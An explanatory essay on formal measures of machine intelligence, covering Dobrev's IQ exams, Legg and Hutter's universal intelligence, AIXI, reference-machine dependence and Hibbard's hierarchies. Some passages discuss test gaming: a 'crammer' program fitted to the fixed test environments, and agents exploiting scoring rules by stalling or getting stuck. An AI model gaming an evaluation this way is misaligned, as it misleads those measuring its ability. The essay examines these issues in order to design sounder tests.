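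Dobrev defined AI as a program whose average success in the chosen set of environments is more than 70%. An examiner can estimate that average by drawing environments at random and having the program play 100 games in each. The most natural definition would have required an average within ten percentage points of TD5's, but Dobrev rejected it because nobody can calculate TD5's score to check whether a program qualifies.

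The fixed mark has its own disadvantage, since there may be no program that can reach it. Dobrev assumed, without giving a calculation, that TD5 scores about 80%. He said he would lower the mark if TD5 scored less than 70%.

The bottom of the range is easier to find. Dobrev puts the score of a program that moves at random, or always makes the same move, at ½. This is because every machine in the set has a twin with victory and loss exchanged, and a player that ignores its observations does as well in one as it does badly in the other. The pass mark must therefore lie between ½ and TD5's score.

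The same symmetry gives a rough check on the 80%. In some environments, nothing the program does affects the result. Across all of these, every program averages ½, including TD5. If they make up a share $u$ of the set, the best possible average is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u + (1-u) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u.$$

An average of 80% therefore requires $u$ to be no more than 40%. Dobrev later tried to generate random environments for a revised test and wrote that as few as two or three in a thousand might be interesting. If the same were true of the 2005 set, and the program had no influence in the uninteresting environments, the best possible average would be barely above 50% and no program would pass. This makes 80% look optimistic, although the comparison is loose because the revised test used a different kind of machine, and an environment can respond to what the program does without meeting his criteria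 for "interesting".

According to Dobrev, a program that scores well below ½ isn't stupid, because it must be losing on purpose. In his 2026 talk *True AI should be a loser, not a winner*, he concluded that definitions based on success miss any intelligent program that understands its environment but pursues a different goal. He suggested looking inside a program to see whether it can predict what will happen, even if it doesn't use that knowledge. The 2005 exam can't do this, so although a high score is evidence of intelligence, a low score is only weak evidence that a program lacks it.

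### Whether the levels are in order

Each level in this definition describes an exam, and a program that passes the exam at level 20 is an AI of level 20. For the levels to work as a scale of intelligence, passing a higher level should imply passing the lower ones.

It doesn't. Every environment at level 20 also appears at level 30, because a machine can have unused states, but it appears there among many others. Suppose that these simpler environments make up 30% of the level-30 exam, and that a program averages 0.6 in them and 0.76 in the rest. Its score at level 30 is

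$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.76 = 0.712,$$

which is a pass. At level 20 it meets only the simpler environments, and if it still averages about 0.6 there, it fails. Such a program might spend 80 of its 100 games looking for complicated rules that a simple environment doesn't have, drawing level with chance, and then win the last 20. It would be an odd program, but the definition doesn't exclude it.

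Giving a program level $N$ only if it passes at every level from 1 to $N$ would put the levels in order. But if no program can pass at some level, no program can be given that level or any higher one, and this can happen at level 1.

A machine with one state always responds to a given action in the same way. Take two actions and five observations, namely victory, loss, draw and two neutral ones. Each action leads to each observation in a fifth of the machines. At least one of the two actions brings victory in 9 machines out of 25, and both bring a loss in 1 out of 25. In the remaining 15 the best available result is a draw, since a game that reaches the step limit also counts as one. Even a program that knew each machine in advance would average only

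$$\tfrac{9}{25} \times 1 + \tfrac{15}{25} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.66.$$

No program can pass this exam, however intelligent it is. With a third action, the figure rises to 0.74 and passing becomes possible. Whether a program can pass a level therefore depends on the number of actions and observations as well as the level.

Dobrev proposed lowering the pass mark where necessary, which would give each level its own mark. Choosing these marks sensibly would require knowing the best possible score at each level. Dobrev had set out to avoid relying on that score because nobody can calculate it for a level like 20.

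The exam works better as a single scale. At a fixed level, with a fixed length of life, every program has a score between 0 and 1, and a program with 0.78 ranks above one with 0.74 even if both are far beyond any human. This ranking doesn't depend on people. It has a ceiling, since two programs that both play as well as TD5 get the same score, and only a different exam could distinguish them. The exam also gives victories in all environments equal weight.

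### Why the human level is unknown

Dobrev assumed that at a high enough level the AI would surpass people. This is true only if there is a level at which some program scores above 70% and people don't. Finding that level would require giving people the exam.

Dobrev tried something similar with his students. He gave them an environment that was really tic-tac-toe in coded form, and they couldn't manage it. He didn't trust the result, because the coding had made the game unnecessarily obscure and the students had only 45 minutes. He thought they would have done much better after training on similar problems.

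The exam is also far too long for a person. A thousand environments with up to 100,000 steps each make as many as 100 million steps, which would take more than three years at one step per second without a break. A tester could use fewer environments, but the estimate would be less accurate.

Even with unlimited patience, a person's level would depend on their training and on how the tester presented the environments. Dobrev expects an untrained person to miss regularities in a stream of symbols that they would notice in a picture, while a trained person would take notes and analyse them. A person might also pass at levels 8 and 12 but fail at 10, because passing at one level doesn't imply passing at the levels below it, and then no single number would be the human level.

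### Global and Local IQ

In 2018 Dobrev revised the exam. He judged the old environments illogical because a Turing machine with a single tape jumps between commands like badly written software. The new machines have 1,000 states, several tapes and subprograms, and no randomness. A life consists of up to 1,000 games of up to 1,000 moves. He also replaced "program" with "policy" in the definition, so that AI is a way of behaving and any program that behaves that way qualifies.

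Some of the new rules are meant to stop programs from exploiting the scoring. A program can now reach a dead end, where no legal move is left, and Dobrev then counts all the remaining games as losses. If only the games up to that point counted, a program that expected to keep losing would gain by getting stuck. A game without a result after 1,000 moves counts as a draw, and another 1,000 moves without a result count as a loss, which discourages stalling. These penalties push a random player's score below ½. Dobrev expected to learn the exact figure once someone had programmed the test.

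He also removed environments with nothing to learn. A random player lives one life in each candidate environment, which stays in the exam only if this player wins at least once, loses at least once, avoids dead ends and receives no more than ten draws or losses for stalling.

The *Global IQ* of a policy $S$ is its average success over all the interesting environments, each weighted by the probability that the random generator produces it:

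$$\text{Global IQ}(S) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{interesting}) \times \text{Success}(S, T).$$

In theory a computer could calculate this sum, because the number of machines is finite, but there are far too many of them. The *Local IQ* is the average over 1,000 environments that the examiner draws once and then uses for every candidate:

$$\text{Local IQ}(S) = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \text{Success}(S, T_i).$$

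(The paper describes an average, but its formula omits the division by 1,000.) Dobrev compares the test to a university entrance exam in which all applicants get the same problems. A policy is an AI if its Local IQ exceeds 0.7.

The cap on the size of the machines was previously the level of intelligence, but it is now one of nine settings that affect the result. The grade is the IQ. Because there is now only one exam, the question of whether passing one level implies passing another doesn't arise. Dobrev said that changing his thousands to millions would give a different definition, though he didn't expect it to differ much.

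### The sampling error

Dobrev wrote that the Local IQ approaches the Global IQ as the number of test environments grows, but he didn't say how quickly. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability theory, gives an answer. If a tester draws $n$ environments independently and the success in each lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average misses the true value by $t$ or more is at most

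$$2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ the margin is about 0.043. A program with a Local IQ of 0.73 could therefore have a Global IQ from 0.687 to 0.773, and the exam would not establish whether it is above the pass mark. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 4,600 environments, since halving the margin requires four times as many.

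The total number of environments doesn't appear in the formula. A sample of a thousand is as informative about a set of $10^{230}$ as about a set of a million, so sampling works well even though exact calculation is infeasible.

The inequality requires independent draws, which Dobrev's procedure doesn't quite provide. To save time, it builds each new machine from the previous interesting one by changing a few special states and ten others. He argues that the new machine will still behave very differently, because most states are never used and the changes cause new ones to be used. But if neighbouring environments resemble each other, the true margin is wider than 0.043.

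### The crammer

Hoeffding's inequality also requires that the program be chosen without regard to the sample. Dobrev's *crammer* violates this condition. It is a program written specifically for the 1,000 test environments, so it has a very high Local IQ and a low Global IQ. He makes the same point with chess. If a test consists of one game against each of 1,000 fixed programs that always respond the same way, a candidate that has beaten one of them once can beat it again by repeating the moves.

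A crammer wouldn't have to be large. With two possible actions, a list of a million moves for each of 1,000 environments takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The program would make a few opening moves to find out which environment it was in and then play from that environment's list. In any other environment it might move at random and score a little under ½.

For a program chosen before the draw, the inequality puts the probability of a gap of 0.5 between Local and Global IQ below one in $10^{216}$. The crammer has such a gap with certainty. This does not contradict the inequality, which gives a probability over all the samples that the tester might have drawn for a fixed program, because the crammer's author picks a program to fit one particular sample.

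A milder form of the problem arises whenever somebody picks the best of many candidates. If a tester fixes a list of $M$ programs in advance and wants every one of the scores to be accurate, the error probabilities add up, and the margin becomes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln (40M)}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidates and 1,000 environments, this is 0.094, more than twice the margin for a single program.

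This matters because Dobrev suggested using the Local IQ to search for AI. A genetic algorithm would keep the programs with high scores, combine them into new ones and discard the rest. Each generation would depend on how earlier programs did in the same 1,000 environments, so the calculation would have to cover every program the search might have produced. The exam would need about 1.4 million environments to keep the error within 0.05 for all programs of up to 10,000 bits, which is little more than a kilobyte. With fewer environments, the search could produce crammers even if no one intended it to.

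Dobrev's remedy is to test a suspiciously successful program on another 1,000 environments, and then more if necessary. This works because the program was finished before the new environments were drawn, so the margin of 0.043 applies again. If the developers use the results to improve the program, that set can no longer serve as an independent check. Dobrev criticised an earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, for ignoring the problem of crammers.

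As a different safeguard, Dobrev had earlier proposed preferring the shortest and most efficient of the programs that pass. For a few environments, a list of answers is shorter than an intelligent program, but only the list grows as environments are added. The calculation for 10,000-bit programs supports preferring short programs, since there are fewer of them and a smaller sample is enough to cover them all, but finding the shortest one that passes is a separate problem.

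### Closeness to the best policy

Each of these exams depends on numbers that Dobrev chose. In 2013 he considered removing the limits on complexity and length of life by letting both grow without end and taking the value that a program's IQ approaches. He decided against it because the IQ would no longer be computable, and because programs that learn extremely slowly would rank among the most intelligent, since a slow start would not lower their IQ in an endless life.

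*The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev, 2022) removes the limits. The program now receives a reward of 1 for a good observation, −1 for a bad one and 0 for any other, and its success is its average reward over an endless life.

To deal with slow learners, Dobrev gives each life a *grade*, which is a list of numbers. The first is the success of the whole life, and the others are the rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. He compares two grades like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ, so if two policies have the same success in the long run, the one that earns rewards earlier ranks higher. He and his students once wrote a chess program without such a rule. It looked three moves ahead and valued all wins equally, so it stayed three moves from victory and never finished the game.

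The rule only breaks ties, so a policy that wastes a billion years and then averages 0.81 still ranks above one that averages 0.80 almost from the start.

Dobrev then defines a best policy in stages. An environment of complexity $k$ comes from a Turing machine with $k$ states, $k+1$ symbols and a starting text of at most $k$ letters, so there are finitely many for each $k$. At each point in a life, the best policy for complexity $k$ is to take the action with the best expected grade, giving equal weight to every environment that fits the history so far. Letting $k$ grow without end gives the best policy overall. Dobrev expects simple environments to keep a greater weight because more machines generate them, as in 2005, but he doesn't prove that this holds as $k$ grows.

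No program can compute this policy exactly. Dobrev therefore defines AI as a computable policy that is sufficiently close to it. If $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ is the expected grade of one policy and $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$ that of another, their difference up to place $n$ is

$$\varepsilon_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{i} (a_i - b_i).$$

The policies are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if $\varepsilon_n$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every $n$. Suppose that one policy's expected grade begins 0.5, 0, 0, another's begins 0.4, 0, 0.2, and the grades are identical after that. The running difference is 0.1, then 0.1, then 0.05, so the policies are within any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1. Because the weights halve at each place, the rewards after the tenth step can change the sum by at most 0.002 in total, so the later part of a life counts almost entirely through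 the first number, the long-run success.

A series of ever smaller tolerances gives levels that are always in order, because a policy within 0.05 of the best is also within 0.1. This is an advantage over the 2005 levels, which are not always in order. The reference point is the best possible policy rather than a person. The definition also has fewer arbitrary settings. It drops the cap of 20, the 100 games and the 70% mark, leaving mainly the factor of ½ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, for which Dobrev gives no value beyond "sufficiently".

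But nobody can check whether a program qualifies, because that would require the expected grade of the best policy, which no program can compute. Even the candidate's own grade can't be determined, because it starts from the average over an endless life. A program that has earned a reward at each of its first billion steps might earn nothing afterwards, and its success would then be zero. Drawing a random sample of environments doesn't solve this, because Hoeffding's inequality requires scores that a tester can observe. The 2022 definition in effect requires a program to be within a limited distance of the best, which is the form Dobrev rejected in 2005. His reason for rejecting it applies more strongly here, because TD5's score was at least computable in principle.

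The paper describes a program that is supposed to qualify. It looks for the simplest machines that reproduce its history and respond within a time limit, then plans $h$ steps ahead using all of them. Dobrev believes that its policy comes arbitrarily close to the best policy when $h$ is large enough, but says he cannot prove it. He argues that the program will eventually either find the true complexity of its environment or keep moving to more complex models. This argument concerns what happens late in a life, but closeness also depends on the first few rewards. If he is wrong, the program that the paper describes as a "program which satisfies this definition" may not satisfy it. Similarly, nobody knows whether TD5 passes the exam of 2005.

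A longer journal version, *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition* (Dobrev, 2025), explains why AI shouldn't be defined as the best policy, as it was in earlier work by Marcus Hutter. The best policy is uncomputable, so it isn't a program, and many different programs could be good enough. Dobrev also proposes that the definition doesn't depend on the language used to describe environments. Describing them as machines with or without randomness, or with other agents in them, would lead to the same AI. He can't prove this either, and he suspects that nobody can.

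A tester who wanted an actual number would have to choose a large complexity and a long life, then measure success with those values. Dobrev pointed out in 2013 that this amounts to using the old IQ with large settings, and the tester would again have to decide how large.

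## Universal intelligence as an average over all computable environments

Dobrev's exams require the tester to limit the size of the environments and the length of a life. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score has neither limit. It covers every environment that a computer can simulate and weights them all by a single rule.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

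$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$ in bits. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights would add up to infinity if every string of bits counted as a program, because the $2^k$ strings of length $k$ would each contribute $2^{-k}$, adding 1 to the sum for every length. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. This rules out enough strings to keep the sum at or below 1.

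The total reward in an environment also has to be finite. A common way to ensure this is to discount later rewards, for example by 5% per step, but then an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix a horizon, since some task always needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game would qualify if its prize halved every round. Some environments give almost all their reward in the first ten steps and others give none until the millionth, so the set includes every possible weighting of early and late rewards.

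With these two conditions, the score is always between 0 and 1. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes the score as the agent's expected performance, with each environment's weight as the probability of meeting it.

### Two agents in three environments

Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits.

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
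|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores $0.25 + 0.03125 + 0 \approx 0.281$, and agent B scores $0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0039 \approx 0.191$. A ranks higher, although B does better in both of the more complex environments and A gets no reward in the last one.

Now suppose the tester chooses another reference machine, on which the same three environments have complexities of 8, 4 and 2 bits. A's score falls to about 0.035 and B's rises to about 0.314, although the agents and environments have not changed.

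The choice of programming language affects which environments have short programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a language with built-in lists, such as Lisp, gives short programs to environments made of lists. A language like Prolog favours environments with logical rules. A developer who wanted a higher score would work on the kind of environment that has short programs in the chosen language.

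Even an ordinal scale must keep its order when an arbitrary convention changes. Universal intelligence can order agents differently under a different reference machine, so a ranking is meaningful only relative to the machine used to produce it.

### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter argue that the score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for any that try to do badly. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a basic learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time.

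The basic learner has limits. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The basic learner doesn't record its own past actions, and an agent that remembers its last two steps overtakes it. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but only an agent that looks two steps ahead has a reason to climb.

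Legg and Hutter made these comparisons by arguing about which agent can exploit more patterns, without calculating any scores. They said it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They weren't sure where a person would rank, but thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain deals with information from the human senses.

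### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI first assigns every computable environment $\mu$ the probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each step, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what happened and lowers that of the others. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

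Suppose that two environments still fit the history, one of 5 bits and one of 8. The 5-bit environment is eight times as probable, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. AIXI must make a final choice between two actions. The first earns 0.2 in the 5-bit environment only, and the second earns 1 in the 8-bit environment only. Their expected rewards are about 0.18 and 0.11, so AIXI takes the first action. If the 8-bit environment is the real one, AIXI earns nothing, while an agent that took the second action earns 1.

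AIXI is therefore optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that it doesn't earn the most in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights. In the game with the twenty ten-dollar notes, AIXI would presumably say yes in the thirteenth round, as any sensible player would. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would overtake it as the tests became broader. AIXI starts without any data, so a fair comparison would be with a training method. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

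The average also hides a weakness in how AIXI learns. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI comes to act optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so. Laurent Orseau later showed that it fails to do so in some computable environments. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. For example, if its initial probabilities wrongly make opening a door look dangerous enough, it may never open the door and discover the mistake.

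AIXI is not computable, so no program reaches the top of the scale. But Leike and Hutter proved that programs can get arbitrarily close, using a version of the score that discounts later rewards. With a discount of 5% per step, rewards after step 90 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A program containing a list of AIXI's responses to every possible history of up to 90 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a program exists mathematically, but nobody has a way to compile the list.

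Unlike Dobrev's 2005 exam, universal intelligence has no best program, because for every program there is another that comes closer to AIXI. This makes the measure useful for grading superhuman systems, since a higher score is always possible and the upper end of the scale doesn't depend on people.

### How much simple environments count

A's win over B depended on the simplest environment, which had 79% of the total weight. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects to this concentration of weight. For any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score, so a few lucky early moves in simple environments could give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one can't make up elsewhere.

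Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor. It makes sense for an agent to prefer short programs when it is looking for one that explains its observations. In the formula, however, the programs are the environments in which the agent is tested. Longer programs make harder tests, so arguably they should count for more. He concedes that the weight can't keep increasing with length, because the total has to be finite.

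Legg and Hutter answer that the weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor. Legg thought there might also be some merit in weighting each environment by the complexity of its simplest good solution.

The three-environment example overstates the problem because it has only one environment of each complexity. In the full set, each long program has a small weight, but there are far more long programs than short ones. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 environments by writing random programs in a simple language and discarding unusable ones. Just under 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had at least 20. Hibbard's "finite number" of environments can therefore be very large and include many complex ones.

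The weights still make it hard to separate two very capable systems. Suppose agents C and D both earn the full reward in the first two environments of the original example, but in the 8-bit environment C earns 0.1 and D earns 0.9. Their scores are about 0.3129 and 0.3160. The order is right, but the gap of 0.003 doesn't show that D earned nine times as much in the only environment where they differed. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a tester estimating these scores from random draws would need about 750,000 draws to keep the margin of error on each score to half the gap. Giving both agents the same environments would reduce this number.

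### Rankings that depend on the reference machine

Replacing one reference machine with another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, $c$ bits. Each environment's weight, and therefore each agent's score, changes by a factor of at most $2^c$. A is guaranteed to stay ahead of B only if A's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's, because A's could fall by a factor of $2^c$ while B's rises by the same factor. In the three-environment example $c$ is 6, so A would have needed a score more than 4,096 times B's. With a constant of 100 bits, which is at the low end of what Kolmogorov expected for reasonable machines, the factor is about $10^{60}$, so the guarantee is no use for comparing any two agents that a tester is likely to meet.

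Hibbard proved that the choice of machine can turn the score into a test of almost any single skill. His construction starts with an ordinary reference machine and a favourite environment, say chess:

- The one-bit program "1" now produces chess.
- Programs that start with between one and $n$ zeros, followed by a 1, run forever without producing an environment.
- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs the rest of its bits on the ordinary machine.

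Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of one half. All other environments have a combined weight below $2^{-n}$, which is less than 0.001 for $n = 10$. The new machine is still universal, since it can run any program after enough zeros. But an agent's score is now almost exactly half its reward at chess, so Deep Blue would rank near the top.

Leike and Hutter extended this to AIXI itself. AIXI gets its initial probabilities from a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can make it behave very badly. For their *dogmatic prior*, they pick any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They then give a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI would depart from the policy only if it expected almost no reward from following it. Because it never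 departs, it never learns that departing would not end its rewards.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI keeps earning one third of the possible reward, while tossing a coin would earn half. AIXI has the highest possible score on the reference machine it was built with, but with a dogmatic prior, its score on another machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

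A tester can also manipulate the score without changing the agent, by choosing a reference machine that gives one environment most of the weight. For example, 99.9% of the weight could go to an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and every other leads to none. Agents that take that action then score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. Leike and Hutter choose an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward, so AIXI scores near zero. By choosing a suitable machine, they can also bring the score of any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

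Under the *indifference prior*, all policies get the same score if rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps. The prior gives equal weight to every version of an environment that can be made by switching the meanings of the actions at each step, so whatever an agent gains in one version it loses in another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats these results and adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

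### Looking for a natural machine

All these constructions are artificial, and nobody would choose such a machine by accident, so the usual reply is to restrict the choice to natural machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged from the start that rankings can change with the reference machine, and suggested limiting its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in a wide range of environments. This is plausible when comparing a very capable agent with a weak one, but two very capable agents may be so close that a small difference decides their order.

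Hibbard recommended an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He also wanted lower and upper limits on program length, so that a few short programs could not dominate the average. In 2011 he proposed a different measure, based on a hierarchy of environments.

Another suggestion is to accept only machines that are easy to translate into a standard one and back. Leike and Hutter calculated that the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs if the threshold below which AIXI abandons the policy is 0.01. The translation in the other direction is also short when the policy is simple. A limit on translation length would therefore allow a machine on which AIXI does nothing. Such a limit also requires a standard machine, which is what the search was meant to find.

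Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate every other machine and looked for a stable set of probabilities over all of them, but no such set exists.

One can also change the agent. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent that runs extra experiments so that its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. They doubt that approaching the optimum is a good standard, since BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter, because every policy is then optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another remedy, *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the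 real one. These changes help an agent recover from bad initial probabilities, but they don't determine which reference machine a tester should use for the score.

### The objection to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. Agreeing on a reference machine would not resolve their objection. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they argue that both simplicity and complexity exist throughout nature and society. People also disagree about what "simple" means. Machine learning has a justification for preferring simple hypotheses, but it concerns how reliably a program can learn from limited data and does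 not assume that the truth is simple.

The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair to Legg and Hutter, because their definition of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter could say that the weights are part of a test and aren't meant to describe the world, but then a high score would be weaker evidence that an agent will succeed in the world.

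Dominitz and Manski start from decision theory, which offers one way to compare actions without weights. An action *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that a dominated action is a bad choice. There is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, because the best action differs from one environment to another.

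This comparison does not rank agents. Neither A nor B dominates the other in the three-environment example, and Leike and Hutter proved that the same holds for any two policies when the set includes all computable environments. If one policy earns more reward in one environment, there is another computable environment that leads both to a point where they act differently, then rewards the other policy forever and gives the first nothing. An earlier proof showed that no policy dominates AIXI, but this is true of every policy, including doing nothing.

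Some weighting is therefore unavoidable, and equal weights may not help. Hibbard considered environments that have finitely many states and never repeat one. He gave equal weight to all environments of the same size and proved that every agent then gets the same score, which is ½ when rewards are 0 or 1. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent visits that state at most once, so it can't learn from experience which of the two it is in.

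This is a version of the *No Free Lunch theorem*. Critics had already used the theorem against Legg and Hutter, who replied that it doesn't apply to their score because the score doesn't weight environments equally. Hibbard similarly concluded from his result that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future. Short programs are one way to produce such environments, though this doesn't show that $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the right weight.

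### AIQ, a version that a computer can run

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test called the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ. They avoided calculating complexities by generating environment programs at random. If a coin toss determines each bit, a given program of $k$ bits appears with probability $2^{-k}$. Because this sampling already favors short programs, the AIQ is a simple average of an agent's results. An environment that several programs produce is sampled with their combined probability, and the tester never learns its true complexity.

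In "An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure", Legg and Veness used a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. They gave each environment 1,000 computing steps to respond and discarded any that took longer. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and they ran every program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so a random player averages zero.

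They tested six kinds of agent, most of them in 10,000 sampled programs, with episodes of up to 100,000 steps. In the longest episodes, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which ignores everything it observes.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
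4. Q(λ), which also credits earlier actions for a later reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures.

Legg and Veness expected this order. It stayed the same in shorter episodes except for MC-AIXI, which learned more slowly than the other agents. More planning time consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Using longer stretches of its history stopped helping at a length of about eight, though the error bars were too wide to be certain.

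To see how much the reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on its tape, swapped the order of observations and rewards, and raised the limit on computing steps. The results were similar each time. This is encouraging, but all the variants were still forms of BF, and the theoretical results concern machines that differ much more. Legg and Veness called these results a single data point, and took some hope from BF being the first and only machine they had tried.

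The agents also differed greatly in design and were well below human ability in most respects, so the experiment gives little information about ranking superhuman systems. No people took the test, but Legg and Veness mention a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in small environments with random transitions. They suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, a score that is independent of human performance can still favour one kind of mind because of the environments used in the test.

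### From AGI to Universal AI

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use universal intelligence as a continuum from human-level AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, an endpoint they call *Universal AI*. Increasingly capable systems could approach this endpoint without reaching it.

They describe this use of the score as "not literal". They place the first two levels by comparison with people, and they don't calculate a score for any system or say at what value superintelligence begins. They use the formula to support the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree and that the scale continues far above the human level.

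Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, which fits the idea of a continuum. But the simplest of them need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains. Even if overall scores vary smoothly, a system's abilities can be very uneven, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others.

Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable environments may not be what matters for AI in the real world. One could limit the set to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer method is to choose a reference machine that gives such tasks more weight. The score's dependence on the machine then becomes a way to adjust it to a purpose. But whoever chooses the machine would also influence which of two superhuman systems ranks higher, and would be deciding what counts as intelligence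 even though no human result appears in the formula.

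## Hierarchies of environments, ordinal numbers and whether levels form one line

Universal intelligence needs a weight for every environment because it averages over all of them. Another way to grade agents is to sort environments into classes of increasing difficulty and find the hardest class an agent can master completely. If each class contains all the easier ones, an agent that masters one class has also mastered every class below it, which wasn't true of Dobrev's 2005 levels.

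### Predictors and evaders

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) defines levels of this kind using a game between two programs. In each round, both programs simultaneously output a 0 or a 1. The *predictor* wins if the bits match, and the *evader* wins if they differ. Each can use the other's earlier bits. The predictor is the agent being graded, and the evader is its environment.

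The agent passes against an evader if, after some round, it predicts every bit correctly, regardless of earlier mistakes. Hibbard pointed out that people get time to learn before anyone judges their intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter's score counts rewards from the first step. He also objected to giving simple environments most of the weight. Setting a pass mark for whole classes of environments removes the need for weights.

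For a function $f$, the class $E_f$ contains every evader that, from some round on, takes fewer than $f(n)$ steps to produce its $n$th bit. If $f(n) = n^2$, for example, the limit for the hundredth bit is 10,000 steps. Hibbard took his time limits from a list of the *primitive recursive* functions, which a program can compute using ordinary arithmetic and loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance. They include $n^2$, $2^n$ and functions that grow far faster. At round $n$, the limit for level $m$ is the largest value that any of the first $m$ functions has reached up to that round, so each class contains the one before it. An agent's level is the largest $m$ for which it learns to predict every evader in the class.

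Hibbard suggested starting the list with small functions so that the measure can separate weak agents. His example begins with the constants from 1 to 100 and continues with $n$, $2n$, $3n$ and so on up to $100n$. On this list, level 150 covers the evaders that take fewer than $50n$ steps.

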